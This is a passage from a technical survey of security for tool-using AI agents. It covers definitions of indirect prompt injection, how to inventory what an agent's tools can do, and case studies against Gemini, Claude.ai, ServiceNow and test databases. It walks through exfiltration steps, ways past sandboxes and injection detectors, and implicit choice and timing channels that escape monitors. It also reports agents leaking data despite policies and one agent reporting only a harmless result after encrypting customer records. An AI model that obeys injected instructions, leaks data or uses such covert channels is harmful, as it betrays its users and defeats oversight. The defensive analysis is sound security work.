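- *Action alignment*: each action serves that objective.
- *Source authorization*: the instructions that the agent follows come from authenticated sources, such as the user.
- *Data isolation*: data flows only where a map of permissions allows.

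They define indirect prompt injection as a failure of both source authorization and action alignment. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the oven temperature comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the task, so it is not an attack. An instruction on the same page to email the user's data would be an attack. By this definition, the injected reply in Meeting Reply is also an attack, because sending the calendar to someone who has not asked for a meeting does not serve Alice's objective.

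Unlike relative security, this approach applies to agents that choose each call as they go, and it counts the unnecessary MRI scan as a failure. It also handles intended disclosure, because a reply to a stranger's genuine meeting request serves the user's task. But data isolation must also allow calendar data to reach that stranger, so somebody has to enter the permission in the map, which brings back the work of writing a release policy.

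Siu and colleagues' treatment of source authorization has a flaw. In their example, a cooking assistant ordering ingredients follows an instruction on the recipe site about which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method, although they accept that the purchase serves the user's objective. But their formal definition allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the objective. The definition separately requires every action to serve the objective, so the source of the instruction never changes the verdict. The payment would be allowed unless the permission map happened to forbid it.

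Intent is also hard to measure. The framework relies on *oracles*, idealised functions that identify which text the agent treated as an instruction, where that text came from and whether each action serves the user's objective. Siu and colleagues use these to specify what information a defence would need. In practice a developer might ask another language model to judge, but they describe approximating the oracles accurately as an open problem. Relative security compares only what the attacker can learn from the two agents, so it does not require tracing an action back to a sentence in the context.

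Benchmarks avoid some of this difficulty by fixing the tasks in advance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a program reports that the agent completed the attacker's task, which differs from the user's. Another program checks the user's task, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly on that check. This is practical for comparing defences, but each pair of tasks needs its own checks. If the attacker's task were to obtain Alice's calendar, the benchmark would record a success even though a meeting request would have obtained it too.

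An analyst can use both approaches informally for an assistant that chooses its own calls. Asking whether an action served the user's request identifies hijacking as well as leaks. Asking whether the attacker could have obtained the same information honestly helps to rank the leaks by how much more they give the attacker. To answer the second question, the analyst needs to know what the assistant discloses in ordinary use, and to whom.

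## Listing what an agent can do for an adversary

A *service inventory* lists what an agent can do for an adversary, who can trigger each action, and who can observe the result. It extends the step in Guttman's recipe where the analyst lists a protocol's unintended services. The analyst compiles it from the agent's tools and accounts before any attack.

### What to record about each tool

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define a tool invocation as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. They include low-risk reads, and an inventory should too, because a later call may send out what an earlier one read. For each tool, the analyst answers six questions:

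1. *What does it read?* The user's account sets the limit, whatever the task. A mail tool that a designer added for finding meeting requests can also open password-reset messages.
2. *What does it change?* This includes changes that the connected service makes on its own, such as sending notifications.
3. *Who can influence its arguments?* In an agent with a single context, anyone whose text is in the context can influence every call. The analyst therefore also records whose text each tool brings in.
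4. *Who can observe its effects?* The observers may include the recipient of a message, the operator of a website, people who share the user's calendar and other users of the same agent.
5. *What do its replies and errors reveal?* Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gives the example of a software build that fails and writes secret keys into its error log. Successful replies matter as well. Dongol's proof that withdrawing certain tools makes an agent relatively secure does not cover tools whose reply depends on the call, and any search tool is of this type.
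6. *What persists afterwards?* A calendar entry, a saved file or a note in the agent's memory can influence later sessions, after the attacker's email has left the context.

An analyst who goes through the tools one at a time can miss effects that nobody associates with a particular tool. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead starts from each lasting effect, such as a sent message or a new calendar entry, and traces it back to every way an agent could request it. An analyst can do the same from each *sink*, a tool or place through which the agent's output reaches someone outside.

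### Kinds of service

The answers fall into seven kinds of service:

- *Reading*: the agent retrieves data that the attacker cannot open.
- *Transforming*: the model summarises, translates or re-encodes data. It needs no tool for this, so a list of tools alone would leave it out.
- *Sending*: the agent delivers text to someone outside.
- *Storing*: the agent puts text where the user, another person or a later session will find it.
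- *Answering yes or no*: the agent's behaviour reveals whether something is true, as when it accepts or declines a meeting.
- *Acting under the user's identity*: the agent does something that others attribute to the user.
- *Spending resources*: the agent uses up money, storage or computing time. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, counts this among attackers' goals and calls one form of it "Denial of Cash".

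Sorting the services helps the analyst judge how much each one matters. Reading and transforming data don't help an adversary who has injected instructions until another service sends out the result, whereas spending the user's money does harm immediately. A single tool call may provide several services at once.

### The example assistant

The table below applies the questions to the example assistant. It assumes typical mail and calendar services, and an analyst would have to check the details of the real ones. The user, the developer and anyone whose text is in the context can influence the arguments of all four tools, so the table leaves out that question.

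| | Read mail | Search files | Create event | Fetch page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | All the user's messages | All files the user can open | Existing events, if the service checks for clashes | Any public page |
| Changes | May mark messages as read | Nothing | The user's calendar and, through invitations, the guests' inboxes | Usually nothing, but opening some links confirms a request |
| Brings in text from | Anyone who knows the user's address | Anyone who can share a file with the user | Anyone whose event appears in a clash warning | Anyone who can publish on the page |
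| Effects visible to | Usually nobody outside | Usually nobody outside | Guests and people who share the calendar | The site's operator |
| Replies and errors reveal | Whether a matching message exists | Whether a matching file exists | Whether a slot is free | Whether a page exists |
| Persists afterwards | Read markers | Perhaps a search history | The event and its text | The request, in the site's log |
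| Main services | Reading | Reading | Sending, storing, answering, acting as the user | Sending, sometimes acting as the user |

An assistant that can create calendar events but has no tool for sending mail may seem unable to write to anyone, so its designer would probably overlook invitations. The model chooses each event's guests, title and description, so an invitation can carry any text to any address from the user's account. An analyst who looks for every action that sends a message to outsiders will find the invitation, but one who starts with "create event" may record only a change to the calendar. Once the invitation is listed, the designer can limit guests to approved addresses or stop the assistant from inviting guests.

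The assistant's final answer also belongs in the inventory, although no tool call produces it. An injection can make the assistant give the user a false figure, and a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot block it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a similar gap for content that an agent is allowed to write. In its tests of two small models behind a monitor, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against one model and 12 of 156 against the other. All 14 successful attacks came from a single task, in which the agent falsified content while staying within the policy.

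### Published lists

Researchers have made several lists for agents in general. They differ in what they count, and none replaces an inventory of a particular agent.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tests 16 attacks on four open-source agents. The best known, OpenClaw, runs on the user's machine and can install third-party *skills*, which are written instructions for a task, sometimes bundled with programs. The other three are IronClaw, a version built for security; Nanobot, a deliberately small one; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

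The researchers derived 16 attacks from the protections that operating systems provide. Two attacks concern the interface to the machine, five the separation of users and skills, five the sandbox, two communication with outsiders, and two the logs. In 11 of the attacks, the attacker is someone who can message the agent, and the other five come through a skill. Many of these attackers therefore have more access than an adversary who relies on prompt injection. Monitoring software in the operating system recorded what each agent did. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts.

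| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Two attacks succeeded on all four agents. One obtained a secret that another user had given the agent, and the other made the agent message a person who had not contacted it. Pirch and colleagues note that every agent readily sent such messages, although the designers had built the agents around replying. As with the calendar invitation, the oversight was that the designers had a purpose for the messaging tool but did not limit it to that purpose.

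These results came from one model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks succeeded on OpenClaw, while six still succeeded on IronClaw. They conclude that the weaknesses lie mainly in the agents' architecture. The OpenClaw result suggests that the model matters more than their conclusion implies, although they did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw, as a determined attacker would. An inventory should include actions that the model currently refuses, because the agent will still have permission to take them if the model or the wording of the attack changes. Pirch and colleagues caution that their list is not exhaustive and that an agent that resists all 16 attacks may still be insecure.

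Dehghantanha organises published attacks by where they enter an agent. The survey reviews about 40 works in full, chosen from about 100 candidates published mostly from 2023 to 2025. It identifies eight entry points: prompts and content, document indexing, document retrieval, tools, cloud services, memory, other agents and the supply chain. For each, it gives the attacker's goals, the usual preconditions and where the effects persist. Dehghantanha also describes five routes and says they account for most observed exploits.

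This helps an analyst check for neglected sources of hostile text, such as a document index that outsiders can edit. But it covers all tools in a single row, so it cannot show that a particular calendar sends email. The survey also proposes a measure called *privilege escalation distance*, the fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. In the example assistant, the model composes every tool call from a context that includes the stranger's email, so this distance would be about the same for all four tools. The measure would help more with an agent whose designer had separated some tools from untrusted text.

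Goel lists six sources of risk in agents that run on cloud servers:

- The agent has more capabilities than its task needs.
- Tools inherit credentials from the environment in which they run.
- Secrets escape through errors and logs.
- Changes persist and affect later work.
- Injected instructions override the user's.
- Harmless calls combine into harmful ones.

A small experiment tested four of these with GPT-5.1 and five tools, including a *shell*, which runs any command the agent types. Each scenario ran ten times without a defence and ten times with one. Without a defence, the agent behaved unsafely in 40% to 100% of runs. The 40% rate came from a task that needed only the tools for reading and writing files, but the agent sometimes used the shell anyway. Removing the shell reduced this rate to zero, although the agent then completed 60% of its tasks instead of 70%. These rates apply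 only to one model in artificial scenarios. Even so, an inventory should include every tool the agent has, because the agent may use one that its designer didn't expect a task to need.

### Tools added at run time

An inventory goes out of date when the agent's tools change, and many agents can acquire tools while running. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to *servers*, programs that provide tools. The harness requests a server's list of tools and adds their names, descriptions and arguments to the model's context. This list may differ from the one an analyst saw when inspecting the agent last week.

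According to Surapani and colleagues, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) identified 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

A new server also affects the entries for existing tools. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a 2025 post on a security blog, explains that the server's operator writes the tool descriptions, which enter the agent's context before it calls any of the server's tools. The post demonstrates in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor that a description can change the answer to a simple sum, which needs no tool. The analyst must therefore add the server's operator to the people who can influence every call the agent makes. Reading the descriptions first may not be enough, because the post also shows that they can contain characters that the model processes but the interface does not display.

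Skills create a related problem. A skill describes how to reach a goal but leaves the model to choose which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different contexts. Pirch and colleagues add that a malicious skill can replace the program behind a trusted tool, which changes the tool's behaviour but not its name in the inventory.

They recommend that designers fix the set of registered tools, record where each one came from and check its arguments. Zhu and Wang apply a similar rule to the inventory. Any change to a tool or to the way it reaches a resource requires a new version, and the system blocks new tools until someone adds them to the inventory. This keeps the list accurate but removes much of the convenience of discovering tools automatically.

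### General-purpose tools

A shell is one entry in a list of tools, but it can run any program on the machine, including programs the agent has just written. A browser logged in to the user's accounts can likewise use any function those websites offer. It isn't possible to make a useful list of individual commands or clicks for either tool.

An analyst can list what the agent's environment makes available. In one of Goel's scenarios, a coding agent needs a shell to run tests. Its container holds secret keys, can reach internal services and can write to a shared disk. Every command the agent runs has all three kinds of access, so the list should include them as available to anyone who can influence a command. Removing the keys from the container takes one item off the list without restricting the shell.

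With this approach, the analyst has to trace the effects of an action beyond the agent's own container. In another of Goel's scenarios, an agent in a restricted container can start an automated process that tests and deploys software. That process runs outside the container and has permission to change the live system. If the analyst lists only what the container can reach, the inventory will omit the most powerful service.

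Sandboxes can make an agent's environment small enough to list. IronClaw runs some of its tools in a sandbox with access only to a workspace folder and approved web addresses. Four of the five sandbox attacks failed against it, but the fifth changed its configuration. Pirch and colleagues warn that a sandbox offers incomplete protection if a skill can reach an unrestricted shell or use an unfiltered channel.

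### Several routes to the same resource

An agent may be able to reach the same resource in several ways. For example, it might create a calendar event by clicking a button, typing a command, calling the calendar's API, running a script or using an MCP tool. An inventory that lists only one of these routes will seem complete to someone thinking about calendars, and a rule that guards only that route will leave the others open.

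Operating systems reduce this problem by sending similar requests through one narrow interface. Pirch and colleagues give the example of Unix-like systems, where almost every attempt to read stored data uses the same system call. The agents they studied have no equivalent, because each skill can include its own way of reading files or browsing the web.

Zhu and Wang propose a way to check that every listed route goes through a guard. Their test system has 12 kinds of effect, such as sending a message or cancelling an event, and five interfaces for each, which gives 60 routes. They draw the routes as a graph from each request to its lasting effect, then delete the guard. If any request can still reach its effect, a route bypasses the guard.

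They also compared several controls on 1,732 scenarios generated from these routes. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right verdict in 576 scenarios, or 33%. A single policy for all five interfaces was right in 1,440, or 83%. It failed on the remaining 292, which involved approvals reused on another route, changes made between approval and action, and harmful combinations of actions. The full protocol was right in all 1,732.

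The perfect score shows that the protocol follows its own specification. It provides little evidence about whether the list is missing routes, because the scenarios came from the same 60 routes. The checker rejected lists when the researchers had removed a route, since it required one for every pairing of effect and interface. But it could not have detected a sixth interface that nobody had declared. Zhu and Wang have not released their code or data, so others cannot repeat the tests.

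They are explicit about the assumptions behind their proofs. Three of these apply to any claim that an inventory is complete:

- The list matches the deployed system exactly, for one fixed version.
- The description of each route includes all its effects on security.
- The services that carry out the actions have no hidden effects.

A proof about the graph cannot establish the first assumption, because the graph is drawn from the list. Zhu and Wang recommend gathering evidence from both ends of each route. Searching the source code finds many routes but can miss those that a program creates while it runs. The calendar or mail service's records show which actions took place, including any that no listed route could have produced, but they don't show routes that have never been used.

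### When a complete list is feasible

A complete list is a realistic aim for an agent with a few fixed tools and *typed* arguments, which accept only a declared kind of value, such as a date or a name from a list. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* makes this point about industrial equipment, where an agent might change a setting within numerical limits. It puts shell actions in the same category, but they can belong there only if the shell accepts a fixed set of commands. Zhu and Wang exclude free-form shell programs from their results for this reason.

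Suppose the example assistant can create only half-hour events in the next 30 days, with 16 possible times a day, one guest from a list of 50 contacts and no text of its own. This allows 30 × 16 × 50 = 24,000 possible calls. An analyst can describe them all in one sentence, and a monitor can check each one exactly. If the designer adds a free-text description field, the analyst can still list the service but not everything the assistant might send through it.

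The same distinction applies to agents that follow a fixed plan. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) models such agents with a language that has only five kinds of command: read trusted input, read untrusted content, request a tool, compute on memory and start a new session with the model. An analyst can list every kind of step these agents take, but that list does not give every possible message, because the plan computes the arguments of each tool request from the agent's memory.

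An analyst cannot list everything an attacker could do with an agent that has an open shell, a logged-in browser or tools that change without review. It is safer to record the known services and assume that an attacker can use anything else the environment permits. If that risk is unacceptable, the designer can replace the general tool with several narrow ones, starting with those the agent's usual tasks require.

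## Data and authority gained through permitted actions

The simplest way an agent can serve an attacker is by making a permitted call that puts private data where the attacker can read it, or that uses access the attacker lacks. Security researchers have demonstrated both in products from Google, Anthropic and ServiceNow, and in test systems modelled on business software. The access checks mostly worked as intended, but they covered which tool or destination the agent used, not whose data it sent or who had prompted the call.

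### Writing where the attacker can read

Google's assistant Gemini answers questions about a user's calendar by reading the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events, as Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains. It can also create events. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that an attacker could use these two abilities to learn about a stranger's private meetings.

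The attacker needed only to send the target a calendar invitation. The Hacker News gives the steps from Miggo's report:

1. The attacker writes instructions in the invitation's description.
2. The user later asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday, and Gemini reads the invitation while answering.
3. Gemini follows the instructions. It summarises the user's meetings for a particular day, creates a new event and puts the summary in that event's description.
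4. Gemini gives the user a harmless reply.
5. The attacker opens the new event and reads the summary.

The last step depends on the calendar's settings. Miggo found that many companies' settings let the attacker see the new event. With settings that kept new events private, the same call would have stored the summary where the attacker couldn't read it.

Google already used a separate model to detect malicious prompts, and had added defences after another company, SafeBreach, demonstrated an attack through calendar invitations in August 2025. According to Dataconomy (2026), Miggo's instructions got past the detector because they looked harmless. SecurityWeek notes that any user might give Gemini similar instructions. Someone could well want a summary of Tuesday's meetings in a new calendar entry. The request was harmful because of who wrote it and who could read the result, and a detector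 can't determine either from the wording.

Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it. Writing for Google's AI security team in April, Gavish (2026) said in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. They therefore have good reason to limit what an injection can do as well as try to detect it. If the events that Gemini creates were visible only to the user, this leak would fail however the attacker worded the invitation.

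### An approved destination and the attacker's account

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's assistant Claude runs code in a sandbox that can connect only to a short list of approved hosts. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a report for the company Oasis Security, describes how an attacker could still extract a user's past conversations.

The attack began with a link that opened a new chat with a prompt already typed. The attacker could hide further instructions in the link, inside formatting tags that the text box did not display. When the user pressed Enter, Claude received both the visible and hidden text as the user's own message, so a defence that marks outside content as untrusted would have missed the attack. Luz also found that a redirect on Anthropic's website would let an attacker distribute such links through search advertisements that displayed Anthropic's address.

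The hidden text contained instructions for Claude to find a sensitive conversation in the user's history and send it out. According to *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), the fetch tool did not work for this because Claude declined to fetch suspicious-looking addresses and the tool was unavailable at the start of a chat. The sandbox blocked connections to an attacker's server but allowed connections to Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude. Code in the sandbox can have good reasons to call that service.

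Each call to the API includes a key that identifies the caller's account. Luz first thought of having Claude send the conversation as a prompt under the attacker's key, but Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. Luz succeeded by having Claude write the conversation to a file and upload it to the API's file storage with the attacker's key. The attacker could not download the file, but could start a conversation with Claude from the same account and ask it to repeat the file's contents.

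The network rule checked the host but not the account. All of Anthropic's API customers connect to the same host, so a rule that approves the host also approves every customer's storage. Any service that many people share, such as a file-sharing site, has the same problem.

In Hardy's confused deputy case, the compiler overwrote the billing file using its own authority, which the customer lacked. Here, Claude used the user's authority to read the conversation and the attacker's to upload it. To prevent the upload, the sandbox would have had to accept only credentials for the user's own account, or block file uploads. Requiring a valid credential would not have helped, because the attacker's key was valid.

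According to Luz, Anthropic fixed the hidden-text injection and was working on the upload route and the redirect. Oasis Security later reported an attack from Claude's desktop app that used the same upload route, which the injection fix had left open. This attack delivered its instructions through a crafted link, which started the injected prompt without the user pressing Enter.

### Passing a request to better-equipped agents

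ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist platform runs agents that can find each other and share tasks. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had used this feature to reach data through an agent that could not have obtained it alone.

Aaron Costello, who led the research, describes the test in a post for AppOmni. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy the text of someone else's ticket into the new one.

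When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the categorising agent read the description and called the record-management agent. That agent opened the protected ticket and copied its text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The access rules applied correctly at each step. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, so the rule protecting the ticket allowed the administrator's agents to access it, though it blocked the attacker. The attacker thus used the administrator's access without a password. In other tests, Costello induced agents to email the contents of records and to give a user the administrator role. That role is more useful to an attacker than one ticket, because its holder can act directly, without further injections.

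An inventory that covered only the categorising agent would have missed this, because an inventory also has to include whatever the agent can ask other agents to do. Those connections are easy to overlook in Now Assist because the available models support discovery, and the platform groups agents published to the same channel into a team and makes published agents discoverable by default.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company said it would not change the system, but it revised its documentation to explain the risk. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that ServiceNow emailed its customers and that the feature was still on by default in early 2026.

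ServiceNow's reply accurately describes the mechanism, because the company designed the agents to cooperate and customers can change the settings. But the administrator did not intend to give one user another user's ticket, even though each step was intended. By contrast, ServiceNow quickly fixed BodySnatcher, another AppOmni finding, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing only an email address. ServiceNow could repair the identity check that BodySnatcher bypassed, but it had no faulty check to correct in the agents' case because they had followed the rules.

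Costello told AdExchanger that only human review would fix the problem, and he accepted that this would undercut the automation. AppOmni recommends human review for tools that change records or send email. It also recommends dividing agents into teams by task, so that an agent that only categorises tickets can't reach one that edits them. Separate teams take less of the users' time than human review, but an injection can still misuse the agents within a team. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in the risk, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour in its reply.

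### Database tools turned against the organisation

Park (2026), in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for the security vendor Trend Micro, coined the name *return-to-tool* for a similar pattern. Park defines it as a kind of indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against "the principal it serves", the person or organisation it works for. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program strings together fragments of the code already there. The agent's tools correspond to those fragments, and the injected text determines the order in which the agent uses them.

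TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* demonstrates the pattern on three systems that the researchers built to resemble business software.

In one system, a bank's customer uploads a passport image and software converts it to text. An agent extracts the name, date of birth and other fields, then writes them to a database. A web page shows the customer the new record to confirm. An attacker adds an instruction to the image to retrieve details from other recent passports. The agent looks these up and writes them into a field of the attacker's record, and the confirmation page shows them to the attacker.

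The bank's customers can see only their own records, but the agent can query every customer's. TrendAI calls this "privilege gap" the root cause. Its *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* adds that role-based access control, which grants permissions by account role, would not be enough to close the gap. The agent's role would have to include reading and writing the passport table, and role-based access control does not restrict which rows an agent reads or what it writes in a permitted field.

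The researchers tried 200 injected texts on each of 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. For most of the vendors, at least one model leaked some or all of the requested data in response to at least one text. A vendor could be counted here because of one partial leak in hundreds of runs, so the result shows that the weakness is widespread but not how often a given attack would work.

**Encrypted email addresses.** Another agent assigned priorities to support tickets and could write to the whole customer database. An attacker submitted a ticket that made the agent encrypt every customer's email address, using the database's own encryption functions and a passphrase the attacker supplied. The company could no longer use the addresses for logins or password resets, so the attacker could demand payment despite learning nothing from the database. The agent then set the ticket's priority and reported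 only that, because its developers had told it not to explain database operations.

TrendAI reproduced the attack on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. All six date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may refuse more often. The agent also had far broader permissions than it needed, since its job was only to change a ticket's priority.

**Authentication tokens.** A third agent read support tickets and posted comments that customers could see. An attacker's ticket made it read a table of login tokens and copy them into those comments. The agent's database connection was supposed to be read-only, but the agent wrote the comments by exploiting a flaw in the connecting software that Datadog Security Labs had already disclosed.

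TrendAI concludes that the attacks violated no policies in any of the three systems, but this attack broke the read-only rule. Fixing the flaw would stop that write but might not stop the leak, because an agent whose job is to reply to customers presumably has a legitimate way to do that and could include the tokens in an ordinary reply.

TrendAI recommends denying this agent access to the token table, which it never needs. The passport agent needs its table, so TrendAI suggests *row-level security*, a feature of databases such as PostgreSQL that would return only the current customer's rows. These were test systems, so the flawed connector was the only deployed software to fix. TrendAI reported it in January 2026 to Docker, which distributed it. Docker removed the connector after it had been downloaded more than 100,000 times.

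*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness that penetration testers at IBM found in a commercial assistant that diagnoses software bugs. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of these could start other programs. The list came largely from the commands that agents used in benchmarks, and the check did not account for everything those commands could do.

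An attacker who could only report a bug could run programs on the assistant's servers. The attacker used formatting to hide instructions in the report, and they took effect when the project's owner tagged the report for the assistant. From those servers, the testers could reach stored copies of other projects. The developers had treated a tag as consent to everything the assistant did afterwards, but the owner had seen only the visible text and had agreed only to have that bug diagnosed.

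### Extra details in an ordinary tool call

An agent can also leak data while doing the right task with the right tool, by including more data in a call than it should. For example, a support agent may need to know a customer's occupation to route a request, but that does not justify sending it to a marketing service. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models make this mistake when an attacker encourages it.

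Each test gave a model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The model had to write a tool call containing background for a product offer. The call's format had room for all four details, but the experiment's policy prohibited including any of them.

The researchers tested the model at six levels of pressure. At the lowest level, the prompt contained empty fields for the details and no attacker text. The other five levels added a memo from the attacker, which ranged from a request for age information to a claim that a compliance manager had overridden the policy.

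They also varied how much of the policy the model could see: no rule, a general instruction to minimise data, an explicit ban on the four details, or a ban that also named the purpose and destination and took precedence over any memo. Five models each ran all 24 combinations once. A session counted as a leak if any of the four values appeared exactly in the call's arguments.

| Model | No rule | Minimise data | Explicit ban | Ban with precedence | Total |
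|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 18 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 24 |
| All models | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 60 of 120 |

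Half the sessions leaked, and the leaks contained an average of 3.25 of the four details. When the model could see a rule, 40 of 90 sessions leaked. The strongest rule stopped all leaks from both DeepSeek models, but the Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. There were too few sessions to rank the models. Haiku's total also makes it look better than it should, because 10 of its 24 responses contained no usable tool call and were counted as not leaking.

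Some of these leaks required no injection. Both DeepSeek models leaked in every session that had no visible rule, including the one in which the attacker had written nothing and the empty fields were enough to prompt the leak. However, these models had not been told to withhold the details, so this was ordinary oversharing.

Dong and colleagues do not break down the results for sessions with a visible rule by pressure level, so it is less clear what happens in those sessions without an injection. Only 15 of the 90 sessions had no memo, so at least 25 of the 40 leaks occurred with a memo present. Some of those leaks might have occurred without it.

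A smaller experiment tested whether a customer's income could affect a call without appearing in it. The two DeepSeek models made 60 calls for customers with three different incomes, under an explicit ban and an attacker's memo. None of the calls contained the income, and all 60 offered the same product tier. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, the models chose the correct tier in all 30 calls.

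The absence of copying is surprising, because the same models had copied the income in 5 of 12 sessions of the main experiment despite an explicit ban. This may be because the smaller experiment allowed them to enter a label instead, stating that use of the income was not authorised. Having something harmless to enter may help a model under pressure to complete a form, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

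The researchers captured the calls without sending them, so the results show only what models propose. A monitor could still block these calls, but it would have to inspect their arguments. The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions, and none of their responses contained the phrases the researchers used to detect an admitted exception to the policy. In a replay, a prototype monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed the 3 authorised ones. It recognises only exact values and conversions registered beforehand, so a model could still leak an occupation by paraphrasing it.

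### Evidence of attacks in use

All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. Miggo, Oasis and AppOmni worked with real products, IBM tested an isolated copy of one, and TrendAI and Dong et al. used simulated systems and invented data. The demonstrations show that permitted actions can serve an attacker, but not how often criminals exploit them.

Google looked for real attempts at indirect prompt injection by searching for known patterns in an archive of the public web that adds 2–3 billion pages a month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the search focused on static sites such as blogs and forums and excluded social media. SecurityWeek reports that Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. The remaining results included pranks, attempts to keep agents away, efforts to influence search results and some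 malicious attacks.

According to daily.dev's summary of Google's findings, some pages tried to extract data or make agents run destructive commands, but most of what Google found was unsophisticated. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence in the same week as Google, and *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, also reports web-based injections in real use.

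These findings show that people are planting instructions for agents to read, though an instruction on a web page isn't evidence that an agent obeyed it or that anyone lost data. But a search for known patterns would probably miss requests as ordinary as the one in Miggo's invitation. A web crawl also can't reach calendar invitations, private support tickets or uploaded passports, which carried the instructions in several of the demonstrations. Victims may not notice an attack either, since Gemini gave its user a harmless answer and an agent's logs would show it using its normal tools.

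## Information revealed by choices, timing and refusals

An agent can reveal a secret through an action that does not contain it. Suppose an injection tells the example assistant to fetch one public page on the attacker's website if the user is free on Tuesday afternoon and another if the user is busy. Neither address mentions the calendar, so a monitor that searches tool calls for private data finds nothing to block. But the attacker wrote the instruction and can see which page was requested, so they learn whether the user is free.

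In an *implicit channel*, the information lies in which action an agent takes, how often or when it takes it, or whether the monitor refuses it, and not in the action's content. Checking the arguments of each call stopped the customer data leaks that Dong and colleagues replayed, but it does not help against an implicit channel.

### How much a choice can reveal

How much an attacker learns from one action depends on how many outcomes the attacker can tell apart. With N outcomes, the attacker can sort the possible secrets into at most N groups and learn which group contains the real one. Information theory measures this in *bits*, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Observing one of N outcomes reveals at most log₂ N bits, so a choice between two pages reveals at most one bit and a choice among eight reveals at most three.

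If the agent makes k such choices, the attacker may see any of Nᵏ sequences, which can reveal at most log₂(Nᵏ) = k log₂ N bits. The agent reveals that much only if every outcome is equally likely, the choices are independent, and the attacker sees them all correctly and in order. Anything else the attacker can observe increases N. For example, if the attacker can also tell a fast request from a slow one, a choice among eight pages has sixteen possible outcomes and can reveal up to four bits.

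*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) applies these limits to agents that browse the web, and describes six channels:

| Channel | What the attacker observes | Limit in bits | Limit when N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether a request arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Choice | Which of N addresses the agent requests | log₂ N | 3 |
| Count | Which of N possible numbers of requests arrives | log₂ N | 3 |
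| Sequence | The order in which the agent requests N addresses | log₂(N!) | 15.3 |
| Timing | Which of N ranges the delay falls into | log₂ N | 3 |
| Size | Which of N ranges the amount of data falls into | log₂ N | 3 |

The sequence channel has the highest limit, but with eight addresses it takes eight requests, so its limit is about 1.9 bits per request. The choice channel carries three bits in one request. It also performed best in the experiments. The attacker used it to recover the private information correctly 93.8% of the time, with 3.6% of bits wrong.

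An agent can reveal its user's private circumstances by opening the web page that suits them. This may not look like an attack, because the agent has good reason to open that page. For example, a website might offer separate guides for people with and without diabetes. If an agent helping a diabetic user opens the first guide, the site's operator learns about the user's health from the request.

A timing channel requires no unusual request. Dongol found one even in a monitor that makes the user approve the exact text of each message. Over the internet, though, an attacker can use such a channel only if the delays differ by more than the ordinary variation in network speed.

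### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

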